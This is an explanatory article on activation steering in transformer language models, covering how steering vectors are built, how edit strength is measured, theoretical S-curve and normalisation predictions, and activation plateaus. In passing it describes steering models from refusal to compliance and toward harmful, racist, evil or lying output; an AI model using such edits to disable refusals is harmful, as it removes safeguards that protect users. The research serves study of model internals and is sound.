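# How far activation edits stay linear before a language model's behaviour breaks down

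## What an activation edit is and what "linear" can mean

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, software adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, which tends to shift its output toward some trait or topic, such as flattery, refusal or weddings. A multiplier scales the numbers before they are added. Over some range, a larger multiplier produces more of the trait. Outside that range, the effect can level off or reverse, or the text can become incoherent. Where the range ends depends on what the model does between the edit and the output.

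### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, divides this process into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens and gives each a number. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand values. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, mixing in context from the other tokens. A prediction head converts the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

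The third step is the one that matters for steering. The vector a model holds at one layer for one token is an activation. Each layer adds something to it and passes the sum on, and this running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a layer does two additions to the activation h:

h′ = h + ATTN(LN(h))

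h″ = h′ + FFN(LN(h′))

ATTN is the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens. FFN is the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. LN is normalisation, which rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before the block receives it. A block therefore gets the direction of the activation but hardly any information about its length. LN leaves the stream itself unchanged, and the stream's length generally grows with depth.

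After the last layer, the model normalises the activation once more and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. When there are only two possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit equals the log-odds of "Yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No".

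### Building the vector and adding it

The usual recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means. Collect texts that show the trait and texts that show its opposite, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

Steering replaces h with h + αv at that layer while the model generates. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction.

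The method took its present form in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023). They used a single pair of prompts, subtracting the activations for one (such as "Hate") from those for the other (such as "Love"), and added the difference near the start of the user's prompt in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They chose the layer and strength by a simple search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20. *From Weights to Activations* by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recounts that adding vectors was already a familiar way to steer image generators.

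Later that year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.). The two prompts in each pair are the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters at the end. For example, one question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "(A)" to accept and "(B)" to decline. Subtracting the activations at the answer letter cancels most of what the two prompts share, and averaging over many questions reduces the noise. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

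The experimenter also chooses the layer and the token positions to edit. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models with multipliers of −1 and 1, and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues edited every position in the prompt, and others have edited only the last token. These interventions differ even at the same α, because attention carries the effect of an edit from one position to later ones.

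### Four units for one push

Steering strengths from different papers may not be comparable, even when the numbers match. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that papers usually report strengths as raw coefficients, with no correction for the model. The size of the edit then also depends on the norm of the steering vector, and its effect depends on the norm of the activation. In an extreme case from *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one protocol needed coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model, mainly because of different scaling conventions.

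Researchers measure the size of an edit in four units. The first is the raw coefficient, which is the number that multiplies the vector. The second is multiples of the difference vector, so that 1 means the full gap between the two averages. The third is the edit's length as a fraction of the activation's length, and the fourth is the angle through which the activation turns.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and a difference vector at right angles to it has length 25. Adding the vector twice makes an edit of length 50. By Pythagoras, the activation's new length is √(100² + 50²) ≈ 111.8, and it has turned by arctan(50/100) ≈ 26.6°.

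| Unit | The same edit |
|---|---|
| Raw coefficient, direction scaled to length 1 | 50 |
| Multiple of the difference vector | 2 |
| Fraction of the activation's length | 0.5 |
| Angle | 26.6° |

The first three units grow in proportion to one another, but the angle does not. Doubling the edit to length 100 brings the turn to 45 degrees, doubling it again brings the turn to 63.4, and no perpendicular edit reaches 90. Since normalisation removes length, the angle is closer to what the next block receives. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) objects to the single additive coefficient because it changes direction and length at once, and the two changes can have different consequences.

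Real activations are rarely at exact right angles to the steering vector, so adding the same vector turns different tokens by different amounts. If the activation in the example had a cosine of 0.3 with the steering vector, the edit of length 50 would turn it by 22.5 degrees. With a cosine of -0.3, the same edit would turn it by 29.3 degrees. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises a related problem: a fixed addition doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present in each context, so edits of equal strength leave the model in different states.

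The unit used to measure an edit's size can change a conclusion. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared several vectors for switching a model between refusing and complying. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the median harmful prompt flipped at 0.82 to 2.46 times the difference vector, depending on the vector used. In absolute distance, the flips came at nearly the same point, so the threefold gap mostly reflected the vectors' lengths rather than their efficiency. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while difference vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. An edit of "one unit" in that model is therefore about seven times larger if the unit is the average activation length than if it is the length of the difference vector.

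Edit sizes are easiest to compare between models when expressed as fractions of activation length, and recent papers increasingly report them this way. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each edit by the length of the activation it changes and sweeps from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) keeps the raw coefficient but also reports the edit's length divided by the average activation length at that layer. Neither version makes all layers equivalent. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a fixed grid of coefficients produced edits about 2.5 times larger at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model than at layer 22, because the activation length used to scale them rose from about 75 to about 188, and the text lost coherence. If the edit grew only in proportion to activation length, it was the same fraction at both layers but still did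 more damage at the deeper one.

### Three claims under one word

"Linear steering" can mean that the edit moves the activation h along a straight line. This is true by construction, since adding αv shifts h in proportion to α. It describes only the input to the remaining layers and does not imply that their output also changes linearly.

A stronger claim is that the log-odds respond in proportion, so that each extra unit of strength adds the same amount to the log-odds of the target answer. Whether this holds depends on everything downstream of the edit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the logits of a steered transformer as

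y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

where W holds the stored vectors of the vocabulary. The term αv survives to the end because layers only add to the residual stream. R(α) stands for everything else the edit changes, namely the altered contributions of all later attention and feed-forward blocks. Both R and the final normalisation can bend the response, and the claim amounts to saying that over some range they bend it very little.

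The third claim is that visible behaviour changes in proportion to the edit's strength. This can fail even when the log-odds change linearly. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −4 for the target answer and each unit of strength adds 2. As strength rises from 0 to 4, the probability of that answer goes from 1.8% to 11.9%, 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%, so equal increases in strength raise it by about 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) model steering this way in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, as an addition to the log-odds that produces an S-curve in probability.

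Free-text answers measure the effect of an edit even less directly. Experimenters typically sample answers and have another model score them. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. Such a score need not be proportional to any probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observe that sampling also hides small changes. If the chance that an answer shows the behaviour rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log-odds rise by 4.6, but a few hundred sampled answers will most likely not include a single example of the behaviour.

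A response curve plots some measured behaviour against steering strength. Its linear range is the interval of strengths over which the measure changes in proportion to strength. The same edit on the same model can have one linear range when behaviour is measured in log-odds, a shorter one when it is measured in probability, and none when it is measured by a judge's score.

### The linear representation hypothesis

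The linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space, is the justification for steering. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. The weak form of the hypothesis is that some concepts are directions, and the strong form is that all of them are, or "all or the vast majority" in Braun's softer wording. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that all concepts are directions, but the weak form is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. Most papers that invoke the hypothesis still mean the weak form.

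Either form combines three ideas. The first is that concepts can be read linearly, using a weighted sum of the activation's values (a linear probe) to measure how strongly a concept is present. The second is that concepts can be changed linearly, by adding a vector. The third is that concepts add up, so an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its own strength. Models appear to have more concepts than dimensions, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the usual explanation, that the directions are almost but not exactly at right angles. Moving an activation along one direction therefore slightly changes the strength of other concepts.

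One of these ideas can be true without the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover the parts, and finds a measurable gap between what linear and non-linear readouts can achieve. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

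The part about changing concepts matters most for steering, and its formal versions require less than proportionality. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a definition in which adding a concept's direction only has to make the concept more probable. Braun requires a concept's strength to change monotonically with distance along the vector, and he expects the change to level off at a point that differs between models. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering can work even if linearity is only approximate or local. A concept can therefore count as linearly represented even if steering along its direction works only over a short distance.

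### Ways an edit can fail

The mildest failure is no response, where the strength is above zero but the output barely changes. When Turner and colleagues added "Love" at a strength of 3 without subtracting "Hate", the model still continued a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with insults. We can't tell from a single case like this whether the strength was too low or the direction was wrong.

Saturation means that making the edit stronger no longer increases the behaviour. Sometimes this happens only because the scale has a maximum, since a probability of 98% can rise by at most two percentage points, but that limit doesn't explain a curve that flattens at 60%.

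In a reversal, the behaviour declines as strength increases, or moves the wrong way from the start. The second pattern often appears on particular inputs. A vector that works on average can still push the behaviour the wrong way on some prompts, which are called anti-steerable.

The most obvious failure is degenerate text. At a strength of 100, the wedding vector of Turner and colleagues produced broken sentences that were still about a wedding, so they would have passed a test that only counted wedding words. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers after larger ones degraded the writing. Researchers usually check for this with a coherence score, a measure of how readable and relevant the output is. Breakdown is the point past which the text becomes repetitive or similarly degenerate, or stops depending on the prompt.

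Loss of general ability is harder to notice, because the text can stay fluent while the model gets more questions wrong. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, recast as a choice between two answers. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and steering with multipliers of 1 and −1 produced averages from 0.57 to 0.65. They judged the effect insignificant, but guessing scores 0.5, so the worst case removed almost half of the model's margin over chance. Raj sets the tolerance in advance and accepts a strength only if the plausible loss of accuracy on each of three benchmarks stays within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

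## What the mathematics predicts as an edit grows

### From a direction to an S-curve

Suppose a concept really is a direction in activation space, an idea that Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out to make precise. Bigelow and colleagues build on their work to derive what an edit should do. They start from the additive part of the linear representation hypothesis, with β for the amount of each concept present:

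h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + …

They treat the directions as nearly perpendicular and assume that a weighted sum of the activation's values, w·h + b, gives the log-odds of a concept, and that the best weights w are the concept's own direction d. Adding m units of d then raises the weighted sum by m(d·d). The amounts of the other concepts stay the same, so

log-odds after the edit = log-odds before it + a·m

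where a is the squared length of d and m is the steering strength (α in the earlier formulas). A real steering vector only approximates d, so they estimate a from the model's measured responses.

Each unit of strength therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor. With an initial probability of 2% and a = 2, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, and the probability rises to 13%, 53%, 89% and 98% after one, two, three and four units. The probability follows an S-curve that is steepest at 50%, where its slope is a/4, or 50 percentage points per unit here.

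The initial probability matters as much as the slope. If it is one in a million, the same four units raise it only to 0.3%, and reaching 50% takes 6.9 units.

The shift a·m is also the same for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as a change in the model's prior, the probability it assigns to the concept before any evidence. Evidence in the prompt adds separately to the log-odds. Equal shifts in log-odds can change the probability by very different amounts. One unit raises it from 2% to 13% for one prompt and from 50% to 88% for another. They found the predicted S-curve on yes-or-no questions, but only over a limited range of strengths, and they warn that a large enough edit moves the activation outside the region where the formula applies.

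### A model simple enough to solve

The derivation above allows two outcomes, the concept and everything else. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and several of them may express the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out what happens to each token in a model without attention or multiple layers.

They divide the vocabulary into separate concepts of equal size. In their illustration, the nine tokens are three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Every context contains tokens from only one concept, such as "aab" or "ABB", but the next token can belong to another. Each token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. For instance, a lower-case "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

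The model stores a separate vector h for each context and computes the logits as Wh. Training can set these vectors to any values, which represents the flexibility of a large network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data. Ordinary training came close to this on a small dataset, reaching a loss of 1.3318 when the lowest possible was 1.3317. The assumption is much less secure for a real language model, which constantly receives new contexts.

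The steering vector is the usual difference of means between contexts inside and outside the target concept. The effect of adding it follows in three steps:

1. W is linear, so steering adds to each token's logit α times the gap between that token's average logit in the target contexts and in the others.
2. Under perfect training, a logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. The gap is therefore M(z) = (mean log-probability of z in target contexts) − (mean log-probability of z in the others), up to a constant.
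3. Softmax ignores the constants and gives

p(z, α) = p₀(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

Here p₀ is the unsteered probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. For any two tokens z and z′, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes linearly with α, with slope M(z) − M(z′). More complicated behaviour comes from competition among three or more tokens.

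Under the formula, if the prompt's logits equal the average over the non-target contexts, adding the vector at a strength of 1 changes them to the average over the target contexts. Higher strengths extrapolate beyond that average.

### How a word can rise and then fall

An example with three tokens shows the competition. Suppose "ecstatic", "happy" and "the" start with probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.949, and have M values of 3, 2 and 0.

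| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "the" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 27.6% | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 66.9% | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 69.0% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 47.7% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 25.2% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about 73% near a strength of 2.5, then falls to 69% at 3 and 25% at 5, by which point "ecstatic" has overtaken it. The edit keeps raising the logit of "happy", but its probability falls because the logit of "ecstatic" rises faster.

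A token's probability changes at the rate p(z)·(M(z) − M̄), where M̄ is the average of M weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses it once its M is below. Steering moves probability toward tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising. In the example, the average starts at 0.10 and passes 2, the value of M for "happy", at a strength of about 2.5.

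Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token has exactly one such peak, except those with the highest M, which only become more likely as the steering strength increases, and those with the lowest M, which only become less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak before tokens inside it. Many of those outside it may peak at a negative strength, in which case positive steering only makes them less likely.

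This suggests a useful middle range of strengths, around 2 to 3 in the table, where words for the concept are likely but no single word dominates. At 5, one word has three-quarters of the probability, and text sampled from such a distribution would repeat itself. The peaks also move with the prompt, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to each prompt.

### The total for a concept

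Summing over all the target concept's tokens removes the peaks. The total always rises with strength, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues write it as

P(target) = ½·[1 + tanh((r + ν(α))/2)]

The function tanh is the S-curve stretched to run from −1 to 1. The number r is the concept's initial log-odds, and ν(α) is how much steering has added to them. If all target tokens share one value of M and all other tokens share another, ν is proportional to α and the formula reduces to the S-curve of Bigelow and colleagues. Otherwise, ν plotted against α is a curve rather than a straight line. In the three-token example, the first unit of strength adds 2.03 to the log-odds of the joy words and the fifth adds 2.64, because "ecstatic" has a steeper slope than "happy" and gradually replaces it.

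The tanh shape alone predicts little, because any curve between 0 and 1 fits the formula if ν can be anything. The theorem's main claims are that ν always increases for the target concept, and that it never increases faster than the difference between the largest and smallest M in the vocabulary.

For other concepts, the result depends on how their tokens rank by M. A concept whose tokens have the lowest values becomes steadily less likely. A concept with neither the highest nor the lowest token falls to zero probability at both extremes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this as a return to the unsteered value, but the limit in their theorem is zero. Park and colleagues had predicted that other concepts would stay constant, assuming that concept directions are exactly perpendicular and that the steering vector matches the true direction. Both outcomes seem possible in real models, depending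 on how much two concepts overlap.

### The cost of a small edit

To measure the damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Near α = 0, steering raises it by

½·Var(M)·α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the model's own predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α itself because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss, where the slope is zero. Doubling a small edit therefore quadruples its cost.

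The quadratic law may hold only for very small edits. In the three-token example, the variance is 0.198. At a strength of 0.1, the law gives a KL divergence of 0.0010, close to the exact value of 0.0011. At a strength of 1, it gives 0.099, but the exact value is 0.189, nearly twice as much, even though the joy words have reached only 29% probability.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance", which follows if the model is perfectly trained. A real model's loss is not exactly at its minimum on every kind of text, so a small edit could in principle improve its predictions slightly.

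They also present their work as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, but Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already derived bounds with the same two shapes. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. They assume that the edit's effect at the last layer separates the two kinds of answer by at least a margin Δ. The score B at strength r then satisfies

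B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the unsteered score and λ converts the strength into movement of the final activation. On the log-odds scale this is a straight line again: each unit adds at least 2Δλ. For unrelated questions they treat the edit as random noise in the logits. This gives an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer, which falls with r² at first and in proportion to 1/r² for large edits. When an edit is small, then, behaviour should improve faster than ability declines.

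Wolf and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers and steering its chat version toward them. A strength of 2.5 turned the score from negative to positive in every case, with a modest loss on multiple-choice exams. The theory was less successful at predicting the slope. Fitting the response curves gave a Δλ of 0.5 to 3, while estimates from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. The theorem sets only a lower bound, so a faster rise is consistent with it, but the activation estimates were too low to forecast how strongly the models would respond.

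### When the edit outgrows the prompt

The simplified model's logits grow without limit because it leaves out normalisation, which keeps the logits of a real transformer bounded. In the earlier formula for the steered logits, LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ, the term R(α) is everything that the later blocks add. Each of these blocks receives a normalised input, so R(α) stays bounded however large the edit is. As α grows, αv therefore becomes much larger than both h and R(α). The last normalisation divides out its length, and the logits approach LN(v)Wᵀ.

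That expression does not include the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues thus prove that a large enough edit, applied at every position, makes the model predict the same distribution whatever the user wrote. Cross-entropy then stops rising, since the prompt no longer has any influence left to remove.

The fixed distribution reflects the steering vector. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for the joy vectors included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter", and those for mathematics included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". The tokens for lying were a stranger mix, including "absurd", "thieves" and "truth".

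This limit also affects Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that a large enough edit can guarantee aligned behaviour. Their bound approaches certainty only if the logits can keep growing. With a final normalisation, the probability of an aligned answer approaches the value given by the readout of v, which could be well below 100%.

Normalisation bends the response long before the prompt disappears. The simplest case is an edit made just before the final normalisation, at right angles to the activation. Leaving aside the fixed scaling that some normalisation layers include, the log-odds between two answers become

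(L₀ + aα) / √(1 + s²)

where L₀ is the initial log-odds and s is the length of the edit divided by the length of the activation. When s is 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the result is 3%, 11% and 29% below the straight line. So even with no other nonlinearity in the way, proportional growth in log-odds should fade noticeably once the edit is about half as long as the activation. At an earlier layer, R(α) can end it sooner or partly compensate.

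Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, arrive at a very similar formula from a different starting point. They suppose that natural activations lie near a curved surface, the activation manifold, and that the rest of the model handles an activation less reliably the further it is from this surface. They therefore multiply the linear response by a decay factor D:

log-odds = (β + aα)·D(α) + b

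D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

The constants α₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative strengths. D is close to 1 for small edits, so the response is linear at first, then goes through a transition and flattens.

Xu and colleagues fitted this curve to measurements from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, comparing the probabilities of prepared pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. For steering vectors, the fits accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation. The researchers used the combined probability of the two answers to measure whether the model could still do the task. A second curve, with the decay factor but no linear term, described how this probability fell as the edit grew.

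These fits are good evidence for the shape of the response but much weaker evidence for its cause. The curve has nine adjustable constants, counting both signs of α. If α₀ is 0, p is ½ and L is the squared ratio of the activation's length to the vector's, D becomes the normalisation factor 1/√(1 + s²), which involves no curved surface. A good fit alone therefore can't show whether the activation has left its natural region or the model has divided out its length.

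### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The set included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered the models toward twelve concepts, which were either traits, such as joy, evil and sycophancy, or topics, such as medicine and coding. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B generated 500 passages that expressed it. The contrasting set contained either 500 passages on the opposite concept or 500 that the model under test generated from an empty prompt.

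The single-token plots cover the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. The probabilities of most of these tokens rose, peaked and fell, while a few kept rising, as the theorem requires. The theory did worse at predicting which tokens would take over. These tokens generally didn't have extreme values of M when the edit was at an intermediate layer, but they did when it was at the last layer, where no further blocks can alter its effect. This suggests that the blocks between the edit and the output change the outcome considerably.

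To measure a concept's total probability, the paper sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every edit strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were roughly S-shaped, and its appendix describes the prediction as "partially verified (more often true than false)". Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and edits to early layers gave erratic results.

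In some of the failures, the most likely next token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated before words for the concept could become common. The theorems allow a punctuation mark to have a high M, but they assume that each token belongs to one concept, and a hyphen doesn't belong to any particular concept.

The judge caused another failure. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured probability rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. They gave the judge stricter instructions, with examples of related words that should not count, and most of the early spike went away. The fix is plausible, but they made it after seeing that the curve had the wrong shape.

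Under the original instructions, one related word was enough for a positive answer, even in a sentence that made no sense. The S-curves therefore show how often the concept's vocabulary appeared, and they can keep rising after the text becomes unreadable.

The cross-entropy results are cleaner. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero edit strength and levelled off at large strengths in all the models. Accuracy on MMLU also fell as the edit toward evil grew. The levelling off is the best-supported prediction because its proof covers the real architecture and measuring it requires no judge.

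### Choosing a strength

When Garreau presented this work in February 2026, Taimeskhanov and colleagues still listed a practical way to choose the strength as future work. The published paper proposes a two-step search. The experimenter first finds the largest strength that does not cause clear degeneration, meaning that probability becomes concentrated on a few tokens or the output no longer depends on the prompt. Below that limit, they choose the strength that makes the concept most common without exceeding a set loss of quality, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

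In the three-token example, "ecstatic" overtakes "happy" just before a strength of 4, so the search might cover 0 to 3. With a maximum rise in cross-entropy of 0.2, the second step would stop at a strength of about 1, where the joy words have a probability of 29%. Reaching 77% would take a strength of 2 and raise cross-entropy by 1.2. The chosen strength here depends on how much loss of quality is acceptable, not on where degeneration begins.

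The procedure still requires measurements for each model, layer and vector, because the theorems show that a peak exists but not where it is in a real model. The procedure does avoid testing strengths at which the output has already collapsed.

### What the formulas leave out

The largest omission is the processing between the edit and the output. A middle-layer edit passes through a dozen or more blocks, and the large-strength result requires nothing of their contribution R(α) except that it be bounded. At moderate strengths, R(α) could still delay or reverse the response.

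Real text also mixes concepts. A sentence can be sad, formal and about medicine, and a word such as "cold" can describe weather or cruelty. A steering vector built from real passages can therefore include a second trait by accident, and changing α then changes both. This can't happen in the simplified model, because each token has one concept and each context contains only one.

The theorems of Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe only the next token, but an answer can contain hundreds. Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next, so small errors can accumulate. If an edit gave every token an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, only about 5% of 300-token answers would remain intact. An edit that looks harmless in next-token probabilities could therefore ruin most long answers. This feedback can also strengthen the intended effect, since a model that has written one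 joyful sentence is more likely to write another. Wolf and colleagues extend their bounds to longer answers by applying them at every step, which requires their assumptions to keep holding as the steered text grows.

Under all of these models, small edits should shift the log-odds nearly in proportion to their strength, with no minimum strength needed to produce an effect.

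## Small edits: where the model barely responds

Researchers who edit activations directly often find that, as an edit grows, the output barely changes over a long range and then shifts sharply over a short one, which differs from the pattern these formulas predict.

### Turning one activation

In the basic experiment, a researcher runs a model on a short text and records the activation at an early layer, usually for the last token. They replace it with a slightly different vector, run the remaining layers and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this with larger edits gives a curve of output change against edit size. A flat stretch at the start is called an activation plateau, a region around a natural activation in which small edits barely alter the output.

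In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text and turned its activation toward random targets while keeping the activation's length fixed. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. The KL divergence barely changed until the turn reached about 40 degrees. Turning an activation that far by adding a perpendicular vector would take a vector 84% as long as the activation.

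Part of the flatness comes from the measure. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so its curve starts flat even when the logits change in exact proportion to the edit. But Heimersheim and Mendel also tested artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the same edits to these affected the output immediately. Real activations are therefore more robust to small edits than the artificial ones.

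Their evidence that the model may be more sensitive to meaningful directions has held up less well. Moving toward another real activation seemed to change the output sooner than moving toward an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Each direction was a target minus the original activation, so following it also removed some of the original, which has a large effect by itself. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, real and artificial targets gave nearly the same curves. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier 2024 report saying that he was less confident in the result. The plateau did reappear in the newer data for one family of directions, with edits at layer 6 and at every token position.

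### Regions with borders

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts that differed only in the last word and recorded that word's activation after the first layer in each. They then changed one activation into the other along a straight line in 50 small steps, and measured at each step how far the final activation had moved.

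For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very", the curve was flat, jumped near the middle and was flat again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the two activations lie in separate stable regions with a sharp border between them. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, which they took to mean that both activations lie in the same region. If so, the output still changes within a region, but less than at a border.

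A plateau may be a range where the model's response grows only slowly as the edit gets stronger, with no minimum strength below which an edit has no effect. *Chaos in reason* (2026) offers some support for this. It follows small perturbations of a single token through a whole model and finds that their size in the middle layers is proportional to their starting size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993.

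The borders come from training. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, randomly initialised models gave nearly straight curves, and the jump sharpened as training went on. Among the OLMo and Qwen2 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump was also sharper in larger models of each family. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

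### The feed-forward blocks

Experiments on GPT-2 Large traced the plateaus to the layers after the edit. Researchers interpolated between pairs of prompts in the same way and recorded the activations after every later layer. The flat parts became flatter and the border sharper with each layer, and the number of layers between the edit and the measurement mattered most.

Several layers can together produce this weak response to small edits without any one of them changing the activation abruptly. Suppose that each layer takes an activation that is a fraction x of the way between two endpoints and moves it to 3x² − 2x³, which is slightly closer to the nearer endpoint. An activation that starts 30% of the way across moves back to 21.6% after one layer and to about 4% after three. One that starts at 70% ends up at about 96% after three layers.

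The researchers then froze one type of block at a time, fixing its output at the average over all interpolation steps. Freezing the attention blocks changed the curves little, but freezing the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus entirely. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to feed-forward layers, based partly on their own observations (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, 2026).

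The flat start does not seem to require normalisation. A version of GPT-2 Large without it produced almost identical curves, although that version was fine-tuned from an ordinary GPT-2, so other parts of the network may have taken over normalisation's role. The flat start is probably separate from the bending that normalisation causes in large edits.

### Error correction as an explanation

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory about superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. The slight overlaps between these directions create false signals, which would accumulate if later layers computed with them. A network should therefore learn to suppress weak signals.

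This would produce plateaus. An edit of length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular concept directions adds only 0.1 to each, which might be too weak to pass, while an edit of the same length along a single concept's direction adds 1. The theory therefore predicts that random edits have little effect at first, and that edits along concept directions take effect at shorter lengths.

Plateaus alone are weak evidence for an explanation based on superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel conceded that theirs might show only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unnatural activations. Training could also make a model robust to small changes for reasons unrelated to superposition, or later layers could be moving activations back to a curved surface where natural ones lie.

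Artificial activations complicate the theory further. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds them from the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break each activation down into a few directions. These artificial activations resembled real ones in some respects but lacked their characteristic plateaus, so combining directions of the right kind isn't enough to produce a plateau.

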